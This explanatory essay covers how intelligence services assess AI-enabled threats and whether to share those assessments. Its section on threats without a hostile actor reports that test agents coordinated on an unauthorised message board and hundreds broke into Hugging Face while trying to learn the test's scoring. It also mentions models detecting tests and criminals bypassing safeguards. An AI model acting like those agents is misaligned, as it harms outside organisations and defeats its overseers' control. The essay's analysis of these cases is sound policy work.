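# How Intelligence Services Assess AI-Enabled Threats under Deep Uncertainty, and Whether to Share the Assessments Internationally

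## What an intelligence assessment is and why AI is hard to assess

An intelligence assessment is a government body's written judgement about a threat, based on secret and open sources and meant to inform a decision. Governments have long asked for assessments of foreign armies, weapons programmes and terrorist groups. They now also ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) will, for example, make cyber attacks more frequent or help someone with little training to build a biological weapon. AI is hard to assess because it has a short record and changes within months. Governments also have to decide who else should read the assessments, since allies, rivals and the public may face the same threat.

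### How analysts make an assessment

An assessment starts with a customer, the intelligence term for the minister, commander or official who has a decision to make. Customers seldom bring a question that an analyst can answer, so the UK government's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, a guide to the skills British analysts need, makes refining the question part of the job. The analyst and customer agree on what needs answering, by when, and whether it requires an assessment or only a review of press reports.

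A health minister deciding how much hospitals should spend on computer security might ask whether AI makes hospitals less safe. After a conversation with analysts, the question might become whether criminal groups that use AI will break into hospital networks more often by the end of next year than they do now. The second version names an actor, an act and a date, so someone can later check the answer. The UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets British analytic standards, asks for this kind of testability by wanting each judgement to contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe (PHIA, 2025).

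The analyst next works out what information the question needs and what is already on file, then asks collectors to fill the gaps. Collectors are the services that intercept communications, run human sources or take satellite pictures. "All-source" analysis, as the Joint Intelligence Organisation in London explains the term, combines their reports with material from the press, think tanks, diplomats, academics, foreign partners and private companies. The mix depends on the subject. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had chaired the US National Intelligence Council, guessed before a US commission that 90% of what an analyst needs on North Korea might be clandestine, while 90% might be open for the environment or AIDS (*Testimony of Joseph Nye*, 1996).

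The next step is analysis. If reported hospital break-ins have risen, the cause may be AI, a growing number of criminals, or hospitals reporting incidents more reliably. Analysts have to compare these explanations and state which assumptions their conclusion depends on. The Joint Intelligence Organisation compares analysis to finding and fitting the pieces of a jigsaw. Assessment also requires understanding the whole picture while some pieces are still missing, and explaining to the customer why it matters.

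Colleagues challenge the draft before it goes out. In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Organisation usually writes the paper, and the Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of senior officials from across government, reviews and endorses it. Several bodies are involved partly because each has a characteristic slant. Nye thought that in about eight cases out of ten the State Department's analysts were more optimistic, the Defense Department's more pessimistic and the CIA's in between. He attributed this to the people they served, since diplomats look for signs of hope and generals want to know the worst they might meet. This was an insider's impression, not a count, but it suggests why one department's view is a poor substitute for several. Agreement can also hide a real dispute. Both PHIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, require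 analysts to tell customers about significant disagreements between bodies; the American rule is in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015).

The finished paper usually opens with a few key judgements. Analysts express how likely these are in words from an official table called the probability yardstick. Putting the judgements first matters because customers read little. At the Pentagon, Nye relied each morning on a two-page summary and sometimes struggled to find five minutes to read it.

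### Where collection ends and policy begins

Collection and assessment fail in different ways. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) recounts that, before a passenger tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit in December 2009, US agencies had information about him but did not put it together. It is not obvious that collecting more information would have helped.

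Analysts are expected to refrain from giving policy advice, because an analyst who recommends a course of action has a reason to read the evidence in its favour. ODNI forbids analysts to shape an assessment to advocate a policy. The UK government allows its most expert analysts to explore the costs and risks of an option as long as they do not stray into making policy. Describing the practice from the customer's perspective, Nye said that policy officials would not ask analysts what to do, but once they had settled on a direction they would ask "are we going to go over a cliff?"

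This boundary is less clear in published cyber assessments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) both judges threats and advises organisations on defending themselves. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, combines judgements about attackers with an appeal to follow NCSC security guidance. That seems reasonable for a public readership, though readers should distinguish the forecast from the advice.

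The bodies that will come up most often are these:

- The US National Intelligence Council, founded in 1979, coordinates assessments across all the US agencies, including the formal papers known as National Intelligence Estimates, according to ODNI's *Who We Are*.
- The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation writes all-source assessments for the prime minister, the National Security Council and senior officials.
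- NCSC Assessment, a team within the National Cyber Security Centre, judges the cyber threat to the UK.
- Australia's Office of National Intelligence prepares all-source assessments for the prime minister and coordinates the country's other intelligence agencies.
- The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of Canada's signals intelligence agency, publishes a national cyber threat assessment every two years or so.
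- The EU Intelligence and Situation Centre, inside the EU's diplomatic service, works largely from what member states' own services choose to send it.

### Threat, vulnerability, consequence and risk

People use the words threat, vulnerability, consequence and risk loosely, and much confusion about AI comes from conflating them. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) defines all four. For deliberate harm, it treats threat as the likelihood that an adversary will attempt an attack, given its intent and capability. A group that wants to poison a reservoir and has no means of doing so is an adversary but not yet a threat. Vulnerability is whatever leaves the target open to harm, and analysts commonly measure it as the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. Consequence is the effect of an attack, such as deaths, financial losses or the loss of a service. Risk is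 the potential for an unwanted outcome, and depends on the other three.

A common shorthand is to multiply them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal group has a 20% chance of attacking a certain hospital network in a given year, that an attack has a 10% chance of succeeding, and that a successful attack costs £50 million. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × £50 million, or £1 million a year. If an AI tool raises the chance of success to 30% and nothing else changes, the expected loss triples to £3 million. But a group that expects to succeed has more reason to attack. If the chance of an attack also rises, to 50%, the expected loss is £7.5 million, and an analyst who adjusted only the vulnerability would miss more than half of it.

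Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence to estimate risk is sound here, but treating them as independent is a mistake. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found these three terms suitable for thinking about risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think-tank study based on workshops with more than 300 participants, also applies them to AI, but as a heuristic, because attackers adapt and defences shift the weak points. AI may also affect all three terms at once by giving attackers new abilities, adding opaque software to the systems they attack, and shortening the time available to respond.

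The definition of threat is also hard to apply to AI because it presupposes somebody with an intent. Some experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists worry about AI systems that escape their operators' control, in which case a weakness in oversight would itself produce the threat. Analysts can still ask what such a system is able to do, but whether the word "intent" applies to it is disputed.

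### Secrets, mysteries and deep uncertainty

Nye divided what an analyst does not know into secrets, which somebody else knows, and mysteries, which nobody knows. The size of the warhead on a Soviet SS-20 missile was a secret that a spy could steal. Whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in a year was a mystery. Stealing his papers would not have helped, because he did not know either.

Assessing AI involves many secrets and many mysteries. One secret is whether a foreign service has copied the weights of an American model (the file of numbers that makes up the trained system). People in that service know, and one good source could settle the question. No one yet knows whether the models of 2029 will let a handful of unskilled people run an advanced cyber campaign, so that is a mystery. Even the laboratories that will build those models can only offer forecasts.

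Some mysteries still yield to arithmetic. An analyst in 1996 could have counted how often presidents in comparable trouble lost office within a year, and started from that figure. The American economist Frank Knight drew the relevant line in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Knight kept the word "risk" for chances that people can measure, and used "uncertainty" for those they cannot. A champagne maker does not know which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share will, and can book the breakage as an ordinary cost. No such share exists for a one-off venture. (Knight's "risk" is narrower than the homeland security term, which covers measurable and unmeasurable dangers alike.)

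Researchers who study long-range planning later developed the idea. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, gave what became the standard account of deep uncertainty. Uncertainty is deep when experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value them. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (2019), by Vincent Marchau, Warren Walker and colleagues, places it at the far end of a scale. At the near end, the future is clear enough to plan for. At the next level, planners can attach probabilities to a few alternative futures, and at the level after that they can only list some plausible ones. Under deep uncertainty, they face a great many plausible futures, or know only that they do not know what could happen.

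Long-range questions about AI meet every part of that definition. The Federation of American Scientists sorts expert opinion into three camps: those who think AI is largely hype, those who see a powerful but normal technology like electricity, and those who expect increasingly autonomous systems. A well-placed spy could not resolve their disagreements, which concern how the system works (including whether an AI can count as an actor at all), how fast change will come, and how to weigh the outcomes. For many in the third camp, even a small chance of human extinction matters more than the ordinary harms that concern the other two.

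Not every question about AI is deeply uncertain, though. In 2025 the NCSC judged that hostile actors were almost certainly already using AI to research their victims and write simple malware. This was a claim about the present, which collectors could test in the usual way.

### What makes AI hard to assess

Analysts do not yet have enough past cases to assess AI by counting them, as an insurer would, so they compare it to something else, and their choice of comparison shapes much of what they conclude. Someone who likens AI to cryptocurrency expects disappointment, while someone who likens it to electricity expects decades of gradual adoption. The Federation of American Scientists traces many policy disputes to such choices.

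AI capabilities also change while analysts are drafting an assessment. NCSC published an assessment of AI and the cyber threat in January 2024 and another sixteen months later. In the second, it warned that "Technical surprise is likely" and judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. That judgement rested on what was known in spring 2025, so it does not describe the systems that have appeared since. Change can also be abrupt. Nye recalled that an estimate based on Iran's own facilities could put an Iranian nuclear weapon about ten years away, but that the time could be much shorter if material and experts arrived from the former Soviet Union. The public release of a capable model can have a similar effect, because groups that could not have built one can get it in a day.

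Dual use, meaning that the same tool can serve peaceful and hostile ends, makes an actor's capabilities weaker evidence of its intentions. A system that finds software flaws can be used to repair them or to exploit them. An analyst who learns that a foreign institute has bought access to such a system therefore learns something about the institute's capability but very little about its purpose.

Much of the evidence belongs to companies. To find out whether a gang wrote its malware with a commercial chatbot, an analyst needs the chat logs, which are on the developer's servers, often in another country. Developers may share them, but they also have products to sell, and the NCSC saw a risk that competition would lead them to put early release ahead of security. The Federation of American Scientists wants governments to be able to check capability claims without relying entirely on the firms'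 assurances. Even a candid firm may not know what its models can do, since developers find it hard to interpret how their own models work, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

Finally, adversaries respond to what defenders do. DHS calls this threat shifting. If one government building gets barriers, for example, attackers may choose the unprotected building next to it. They can also wait, bring more resources or change their method. With AI, the barrier may be a safeguard that makes a model refuse harmful requests. NCSC thought it highly likely that skilled criminals would focus on getting around such safeguards and then sell the resulting tools to less skilled ones. An assessment that tested the model only with its safeguards working would miss the threat from those tools. DHS points out that shifting can still put attackers at a disadvantage, because delay and extra preparation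 expose them to detection.

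## Deciding which AI threats to assess

Before weighing any evidence about AI, analysts have to settle four things: who or what might cause the harm, which harm they mean, by when, and what the same actor could do without AI. A minister who asks "is AI a threat?" has settled none of them. Analysts can replace that question with narrower ones, such as these:

- By the end of 2027, will ransomware gangs (criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment) break into more British hospital networks with AI than they would have managed with their older tools?
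- By the end of 2028, could five people with no training in biology get further towards making a dangerous pathogen with a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of general capability, than with textbooks and a search engine?
- In the next twelve months, will AI agents doing ordinary office work break into other organisations' computers, without anyone telling them to, more often than the employees who used to do that work?

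An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with little supervision. An analyst could reasonably answer yes to one of these questions and no to the others. The questions also call for different experts, since a specialist in criminal forums may know nothing about growing viruses.

### Actor, date and comparison case

The choice of actor can reverse an assessment's conclusion. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the Guardian that well-resourced groups and states are the more immediate concern with biological weapons, because AI amplifies existing expertise (Constantin 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). A weapon requires more than information, and Lentzos still regards know-how, materials, equipment and delivery as big barriers. If she is right, assessors could find little danger from amateurs using a model but a good deal from a state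 laboratory using the same one.

Choosing a comparison case is the step that people most often skip. Analysts use "uplift" to mean the difference between what an actor can do with an AI system and what it can do with other available tools. Suppose that gangs broke into 30 hospital networks last year and 40 this year, after adopting AI. If they had also recruited more people and would have broken into 36 this year without AI, the uplift is four rather than ten. Nobody can observe the 36, so analysts have to estimate it, perhaps from gangs that did not adopt AI.

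The right comparison depends on the decision. An official who may restrict access to a new model needs to know what it adds to the models anyone can already download. A hospital's finance director needs the figure of 40, whatever the cause. A customer who mistakes one figure for the other can misjudge the threat. For example, if five successive models each raise a gang's success rate by a tenth (again an invented figure), none looks alarming compared with its predecessor, but together they raise the rate by 61%.

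The decision should also determine how far ahead the assessment looks. A ministry that needs four years to replace its computers gains little from a twelve-month forecast, while a police chief assigning next year's officers may need nothing longer. But a short-range assessment will tend to find that AI strengthens existing threats, because new kinds of threat take time to appear and today's states, gangs and terrorist groups will probably still account for most of the danger over the next year or so.

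### Amplified threats and new ones

The UK government reached the same finding in October 2023, shortly before it hosted an international summit on AI safety. The central judgement of its *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025* was that by 2025 generative AI (systems that create text, images, audio or video) was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, although it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. The paper drew on intelligence assessments, expert opinion, open sources, and existing and new research.

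The government said it had limited its assessment to the main risks over about eighteen months because AI was progressing quickly and experts had no agreed way to measure and compare models. It also left out military uses. Within those limits, it expected the worst effects to be online, from fraud, impersonation, cyber attacks and child sexual abuse images. It thought AI was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025. It judged that AI might help terrorists with propaganda, recruitment and planning, but that their dependence on physical supplies would almost certainly remain an obstacle to sophisticated attacks.

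People who quote the central judgement tend to omit the UK government's accompanying judgement that unanticipated threats would almost certainly emerge, which meant a probability of at least 95% on the government's own yardstick. The two judgements are compatible, because AI can create some new threats even if it is more likely to amplify existing ones. But the prediction of unanticipated threats specifies no actor, harm or mechanism, so almost any surprise would confirm it. It is a sensible reason to keep money and staff in reserve, but a customer can do little else with it.

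It is also unclear what should count as new. The government judged that generative AI would almost certainly let less sophisticated attackers carry out attacks that had been beyond them. In that case, new attackers would be using existing kinds of attack. A small firm that skilled criminals had ignored would see this as a new threat, while a national analyst would probably record it as growth in an existing one. Analysts who distinguish new threats from existing ones therefore have to specify whether "new" refers to the harm, the people able to cause it, or the kind of thing causing it.

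An existing threat amplified by AI can do more damage than a new one. In a hypothetical example, a type of fraud that costs a country £100 million a year grows twentyfold, to £2 billion. A wholly novel attack that costs £50 million would do a fortieth of that damage but attract more headlines.

The 2023 assessment was also limited by its definition of a threat as a malicious risk "involving an actor with intent". Yet it accepted that people could pose a threat through misuse or mishap, and a mishap involves no malice. In *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, Janjeva, Harris and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, paid more attention to unintended harm. After consulting more than 50 experts, they agreed that generative AI could significantly amplify digital, physical and political risks. They also warned of organisations that trust AI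 outputs too much, or take excessive risks for fear of missing the latest advances, according to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights unintended risks to national security in generative AI*.

The British government discussed the possibility of AI escaping control in a separate document. *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, which announced the 2023 assessment, describes two companion papers. One discussed frontier AI, including loss of control, and the other, by the Government Office for Science, examined what later systems might do. Separating the subjects was defensible, because intelligence reports could provide more information about criminals in 2024 than about AI systems in 2030. But a minister who read only the paper with "intelligence assessments" among its sources would have learned only about human adversaries.

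Britain at first did more of the same kind of work. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) continued its cyber work with projections to 2027 and then, in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, to 2028. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran exercises with national security partners in 2025 to help them plan for capabilities that did not yet exist. Then, within two days in October 2026, the government announced a set of protective measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and the domestic security service, MI5, announced a centre devoted to assessing AI threats.

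The AI Threat Assessment Centre sits inside MI5 and uses specialists from the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the National Crime Agency. MI5 already had comparable centres for terrorism and for hostile states. MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, announced the new centre in his annual speech and said it would "separate the bluster from the realities". *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that the centre will produce all-source assessments.

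McCallum's examples in that speech mostly support the amplification judgement. MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, and he said AI was already "supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders. Ronald and Paton Walsh (2026), in *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats*, report the same emphasis on states and terrorists. The misuse that worried him most, AI's potential effect on existing or even new biological weapons, had not happened yet. So on the public record, the 2023 judgement has held up reasonably well for human adversaries. But MI5 is bound to find such cases more readily than others, because its ordinary work is investigating terrorists and foreign agents.

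### What the US agencies judged in 2026

Congress requires the US intelligence agencies to publish an unclassified account of threats to the country every year. The latest *Annual Threat Assessment* (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) came out in March and uses information available by March 14. The agencies wrote that they were focusing on the most direct and serious threats, "primarily during the next year".

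The passage on AI runs to about a page, under the heading "Technological Challenges". Most of it concerns competition for leadership in AI. The agencies called China the most capable competitor, said it aimed to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030, and stressed the importance of making advanced chips at home. They noted that armed forces had already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, and that it could also aid weapons design, influence offensive and defensive cyber operations, and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous.

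These statements are reasonable, but few are threat judgements in the sense analysts usually require. No single sentence in the AI passage names all three of an adversary, a harmful act that AI would make easier, and a date. The passage also contains no probability words such as "likely" or "almost certainly", though the same agencies used them freely elsewhere, for instance in judging that foreign hackers "almost certainly will continue malicious cyber activities".

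The cyber passage names China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups, but does not mention AI. The agencies observed that ransomware groups were shifting to faster, high-volume attacks, a change one might expect AI to produce, but they neither attributed it to AI nor ruled AI out. The passage on weapons of mass destruction lists bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genomic editing, but not AI, as advances that could lead to novel biological threats. A reader who wants to know whether AI is helping a weapons programme has to connect one clause on page 12 with a passage on page 19 that never refers to it.

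The one-year focus only partly explains these gaps. The agencies looked much further ahead when they had something to count, projecting that the number of missiles able to threaten the American homeland would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They offered no comparable projection for AI, even a rough one with alternatives. They also wrote that they would include threats where early attention might prevent something worse, and AI seems an obvious candidate.

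There may be good reasons for saying so little, since the document is public and the National Intelligence Council offered policymakers more in a classified setting. An omission is therefore weak evidence about what the agencies believe, but it still affects everyone without a clearance, including most of the companies and local officials who would have to act on a warning.

Two sentences in the AI passage deal with human control. One says it is "essential" that humans maintain control of the machines and of how AI is used. The other calls for careful engineering to reduce the risk of AI autonomy before anyone broadly deploys military and intelligence applications. Both are closer to advice than to assessment, since neither indicates how likely a loss of control is or what it would look like. The second sentence also covers the agencies' own applications, so it is a warning about their tools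 as much as an enemy's.

### Do AI systems pose a new kind of threat?

In September 2026 the American journalist Ken Klippenstein used the US assessment to argue that AI "simply magnifies threats that are already there". *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (Klippenstein, 2026) contrasts the agencies' calm with talk of human extinction in the press and among AI executives. He quotes three sentences from the assessment and describes them as all that eighteen agencies had to say about AI's dangers.

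The quotations fit his argument less well than he suggests. Two of the three are the sentences about keeping humans in control, and an AI system acting outside human control is a new kind of threat rather than a larger version of an old one. He also missed the sentence on weapons design and cyber operations, which would have supported his argument better. He bases his main inference on the agencies not mentioning superintelligence or extinction. But they also did not write that AI only magnifies existing threats, and they would have had little reason to discuss extinction in a document focused on a single year.

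Klippenstein's other sources support him better. A Department of Homeland Security threat assessment lists five problems: disinformation, cyber operations and financial crime, extremist radicalisation, the spread of chemical and biological knowledge, and interference with AI systems' own safety controls and training data. He points out that nearly all of these existed before AI, and that the last involves people tampering with machines. He also cites the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the Pentagon, which described AI as adding "entropy and chaos" to problems that are already very hard. He reports that in RAND's study of extinction, every route the researchers examined faced physical and operational constraints.

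This view also has practical advantages. If the adversaries are familiar, governments already have people who have followed them for years and can assess what AI changes. The view also guards against hype. Klippenstein thinks that technology companies profit from dramatic warnings, although he notes that some prominent critics of those warnings have commercial interests too. But his conclusion that this is "not the end of the world" does not follow just because AI magnifies familiar threats, because a large enough increase in the reach of biological weapons would still be a catastrophe.

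The head of MI5 has taken the other possibility more seriously. *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025), his annual speech in October 2025, was mostly about terrorism and hostile states. But he also said that MI5 had to look into the harm that might one day come from "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" (Insurance Journal, 2025). LBC quoted him as saying that he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm.

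That was a decision to study a risk, and it included no estimate of how likely the risk was. A year later McCallum went further. In the speech announcing the new centre, he said that people had no historical experience of facing "an actor which is smarter than we are", according to Constantin's report. The change from "systems" to "actor" matters because intelligence services open files on actors. Still, these were remarks in public speeches, without the sourcing or probability language of a formal assessment, so they are better evidence of MI5's priorities than of the danger itself.

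The two sides are partly answering different questions. The actors Klippenstein describes are all human, while McCallum's remark about oversight and control did not involve a human adversary. The Federation of American Scientists' report *Converging Risks* covers this difference in the first of five questions it gives policymakers to ask about any AI proposal, which is whether the proposal treats humans, humans working with AI, or AI systems themselves as the relevant actor. The others concern the evidence and historical comparisons behind the proposal, the risk or opportunity it focuses on, what evidence would change the picture, and whether that evidence will arrive in time to act on.

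The choice of actor reflects the disagreement over AI's future that divides the federation's three camps. Those who see mostly hype worry about fraud, wasted investment, and distracted officials. Those who see a normal technology worry mainly about brittle systems, excessive trust in automation, and harmful capabilities reaching more people. Those who expect autonomous systems fear concentrated power and loss of control. Each camp can point to real evidence from the present, because the camps disagree about what today's systems will become.

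The federation examines global risk mainly through the second and third views, and treats the first as a useful caution against hype. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit known for campaigning on extreme risks from AI, funded the work. The five questions are still useful, and a sceptic could apply them to the report itself.

### Threats without a hostile actor

The argument gained a real example in July 2026, when some of the agents OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn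 how the test's scoring worked.

The standard way to assess a threat is to list adversaries and judge each one's intent and capability. An analyst using this method in June to assess the threat to Hugging Face would have listed thieves, foreign intelligence services and perhaps activists. OpenAI had the capability to attack, but nobody there wanted to, so the analyst would have set its intent at zero and dropped it from the list. The assessment would then have missed the attack that came from OpenAI, even though it might have been right about every adversary it listed.

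The break-in was also not a threat under the British definition of 2023, which requires a malicious risk involving an actor with intent. The agents were after information about their scores, which is arguably an intent, but wanting a better score is different from wishing a company harm. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents were hostile to Hugging Face as such. An analyst looking for signs of hostility before the intrusion would probably have found none.

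Those who think AI magnifies known threats have a good answer to this. People have been gaining unauthorised access to computers for decades. OpenAI ran a hacking test and failed to contain it, much as a laboratory might fail to contain a pathogen, and governments already regulate dangerous work. On this view, OpenAI is responsible because it was negligent, and the idea of a machine adversary is unnecessary.

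This account is fair about who should pay for the damage, but it is less useful as a guide to warning. The agents had coordinated through a channel that the people running the test had not approved, so an investigator who asked the staff about their plans would not have learned of the attack. The incident shows that agents can enter someone else's systems in large numbers without a person directing them to, but not that they could evade control for long, resist a determined effort to stop them, or cause mass casualties. An assessment should treat those as separate questions.

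Analysts can assess harm without intent if they change their method. One approach is to treat it like an accident and count exposure, which doesn't require guessing at a motive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies give agents ten million tasks a month and one task in a million ends in a break-in. The expected number of break-ins is then ten a month. But this number doesn't show how the incidents cluster. In July, hundreds of agents acted together. A forecast of ten scattered break-ins and a forecast of one attack by hundreds of agents may have the same average, but a government would prepare for them very differently.

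The approach also changes what analysts need to know. They need to find out how many agents are running, what systems the agents can reach, who is watching them, and how often they have exceeded their instructions, rather than the aims, money and recruits of a hostile group. The companies that build the agents hold much of this information, and a service that asked only about hostile users of AI would have no reason to request it. Constantin reports that on the day of McCallum's speech in October 2026, OpenAI told British MPs that more incidents of rogue AI might come to light.

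For now, it is probably best to commission the two assessments separately. A single paper on "the AI threat" will tend to focus on whichever subject has more reporting behind it, and after decades of work on terrorists and foreign states, intelligence services have much more reporting on human adversaries.

### How customers shape the question

Analysts rarely choose their subjects alone. The Federation of American Scientists notes that officials have different concerns about AI. Economic policymakers think about productivity and competitiveness, national security officials think about military advantage and strategic stability, and specialists in cyber and biological security ask how AI changes the barriers to misuse. An analyst who works for one of these groups will get that group's question, and may answer it well without noticing what it leaves out.

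The most prominent new customer in Washington is President Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead on 4 October 2026. According to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026), its mandate is to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and to protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans. Other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff. Trump announced it days after hosting AI executives at the White House and saying they had signed a voluntary accord, under which the industry would in effect police itself.

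By 19 October the task force was concentrating on how to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*. The mandate and this early work call for different assessments. A customer who wants America to lead will ask how fast China is catching up, the subject of most of the AI passage in the March assessment, while one who wants to hold companies to existing law will ask what their products have done and what their managers knew. Questions about companies' conduct lead more readily to cases like the break-in at Hugging Face, although they mainly concern incidents that have already happened.

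Clayton has an unusual dual role. As director of national intelligence he oversees the agencies that write assessments, and as chair of the task force he helps make the policy that those assessments inform. He can therefore tell analysts exactly what the task force needs to decide, and he is well placed to see that their work reaches the president. But an analyst who concludes that the race for leadership is increasing the danger would be reporting that to a superior charged with winning the race. The rule against shaping an assessment to advocate a policy still applies to that analyst, but it offers less protection earlier, when someone decides which questions to ask.

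In Britain, McCallum said that the new centre at MI5 would give the government "a single version of the truth", where departments might otherwise have offered competing views. One agreed answer is plainly better than several on factual questions, such as whether a terrorist group has used a particular model. It is less clear that a government should want a single view on whether AI systems can be adversaries in their own right. Experts disagree about that, and more reporting may not settle the matter soon. British standards already require analysts to tell customers about significant disagreements. The centre could agree on the facts and also set out the rival views on the second question, with the evidence that would favour each.

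## Gathering evidence on what AI systems and hostile actors can do

An analyst needs several kinds of evidence to answer a question that names an actor, an act and a date. A test can show what a model is able to do, but measuring how much the model helps people requires a study of people using it. An incident shows that somebody has used the model, and finding out what a hostile service intends often requires a secret source. Analysts go wrong when they use one kind of evidence to answer a question that needs another, for example when they treat a high test score as proof that attacks have risen.

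### Government tests of models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes many of its test results, while the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, tests in secret. AISI's American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assesses both American and adversary systems. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. Developers often gave it versions of their systems with the safeguards reduced or removed, which brings the tests closer to what an attacker who bypasses the safeguards could do.

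In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known software flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working attack that exploits the flaw (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top American models, which the testers did not name, averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

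That result was out of date within months. Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November, so anyone can now download and modify it. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compares the new model with Mythos 5, which the American company Anthropic had released in June. The testers used three new simulated networks with stronger defences than their earlier ones. On one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network. An official still relying on the July score in late November would have badly underestimated the capability of models that criminals could download.

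Figures for how far one country trails another need similar care. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026. In July AISI put the gap for downloadable models at four to seven months. The two estimates are compatible because CAISI combined results from mathematics, science, software engineering and other fields, while AISI looked only at hacking. The eight-month figure would therefore be the wrong one for a paper on cyber attacks.

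### What companies can see

Companies test their own models before anyone else does, and they can see what customers ask those models to do. Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, told a House hearing that her team at Google was building "the most complete threat picture to disrupt adversaries". Google probably sees more of some hackers' activity than most governments do. But it cannot read its rivals' logs, and no company can monitor a model that a criminal has downloaded and runs on their own computer.

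Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 is a typical account of misuse. It describes a criminal who used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The evidence that the crime happened is strong, because a developer can read what the user asked for and what the model did. But the investigation covered one operation, with no sample or comparison group, so it cannot show how many other criminals were doing the same with other products, or what this one would have managed without AI. Anthropic's disclosure of an AI-run espionage campaign that November has the same gaps.

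Companies also choose which cases to publish, and a report about a criminal who went unnoticed for a year is worse publicity for the security team than one about a criminal caught quickly. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent clumsy users.

### Controlled studies of uplift

Researchers measure uplift directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI and comparing how well they do. The research group Active Site ran such a trial in summer 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use AI models. The tasks were harmless, but together they resembled the laboratory work of building a virus from genetic material.

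Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

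That range runs from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling. "No significant uplift" is therefore an accurate description of the main result, but shortening it to "no uplift" changes the meaning. With only nine completions, the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect on the full sequence. It also tested novices using the models of mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about trained biologists or today's models. These limits are hard to avoid, since a laboratory trial takes months and nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a real weapon.

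### Incidents and reporting schemes

Incidents happen under real conditions, which even a good trial can only imitate. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR could investigate how many agents took part and what they were trying to do. But to estimate how often agents break into systems, analysts would also need to know how many similar runs ended without a break-in.

Governments have started to require AI developers to report safety incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.

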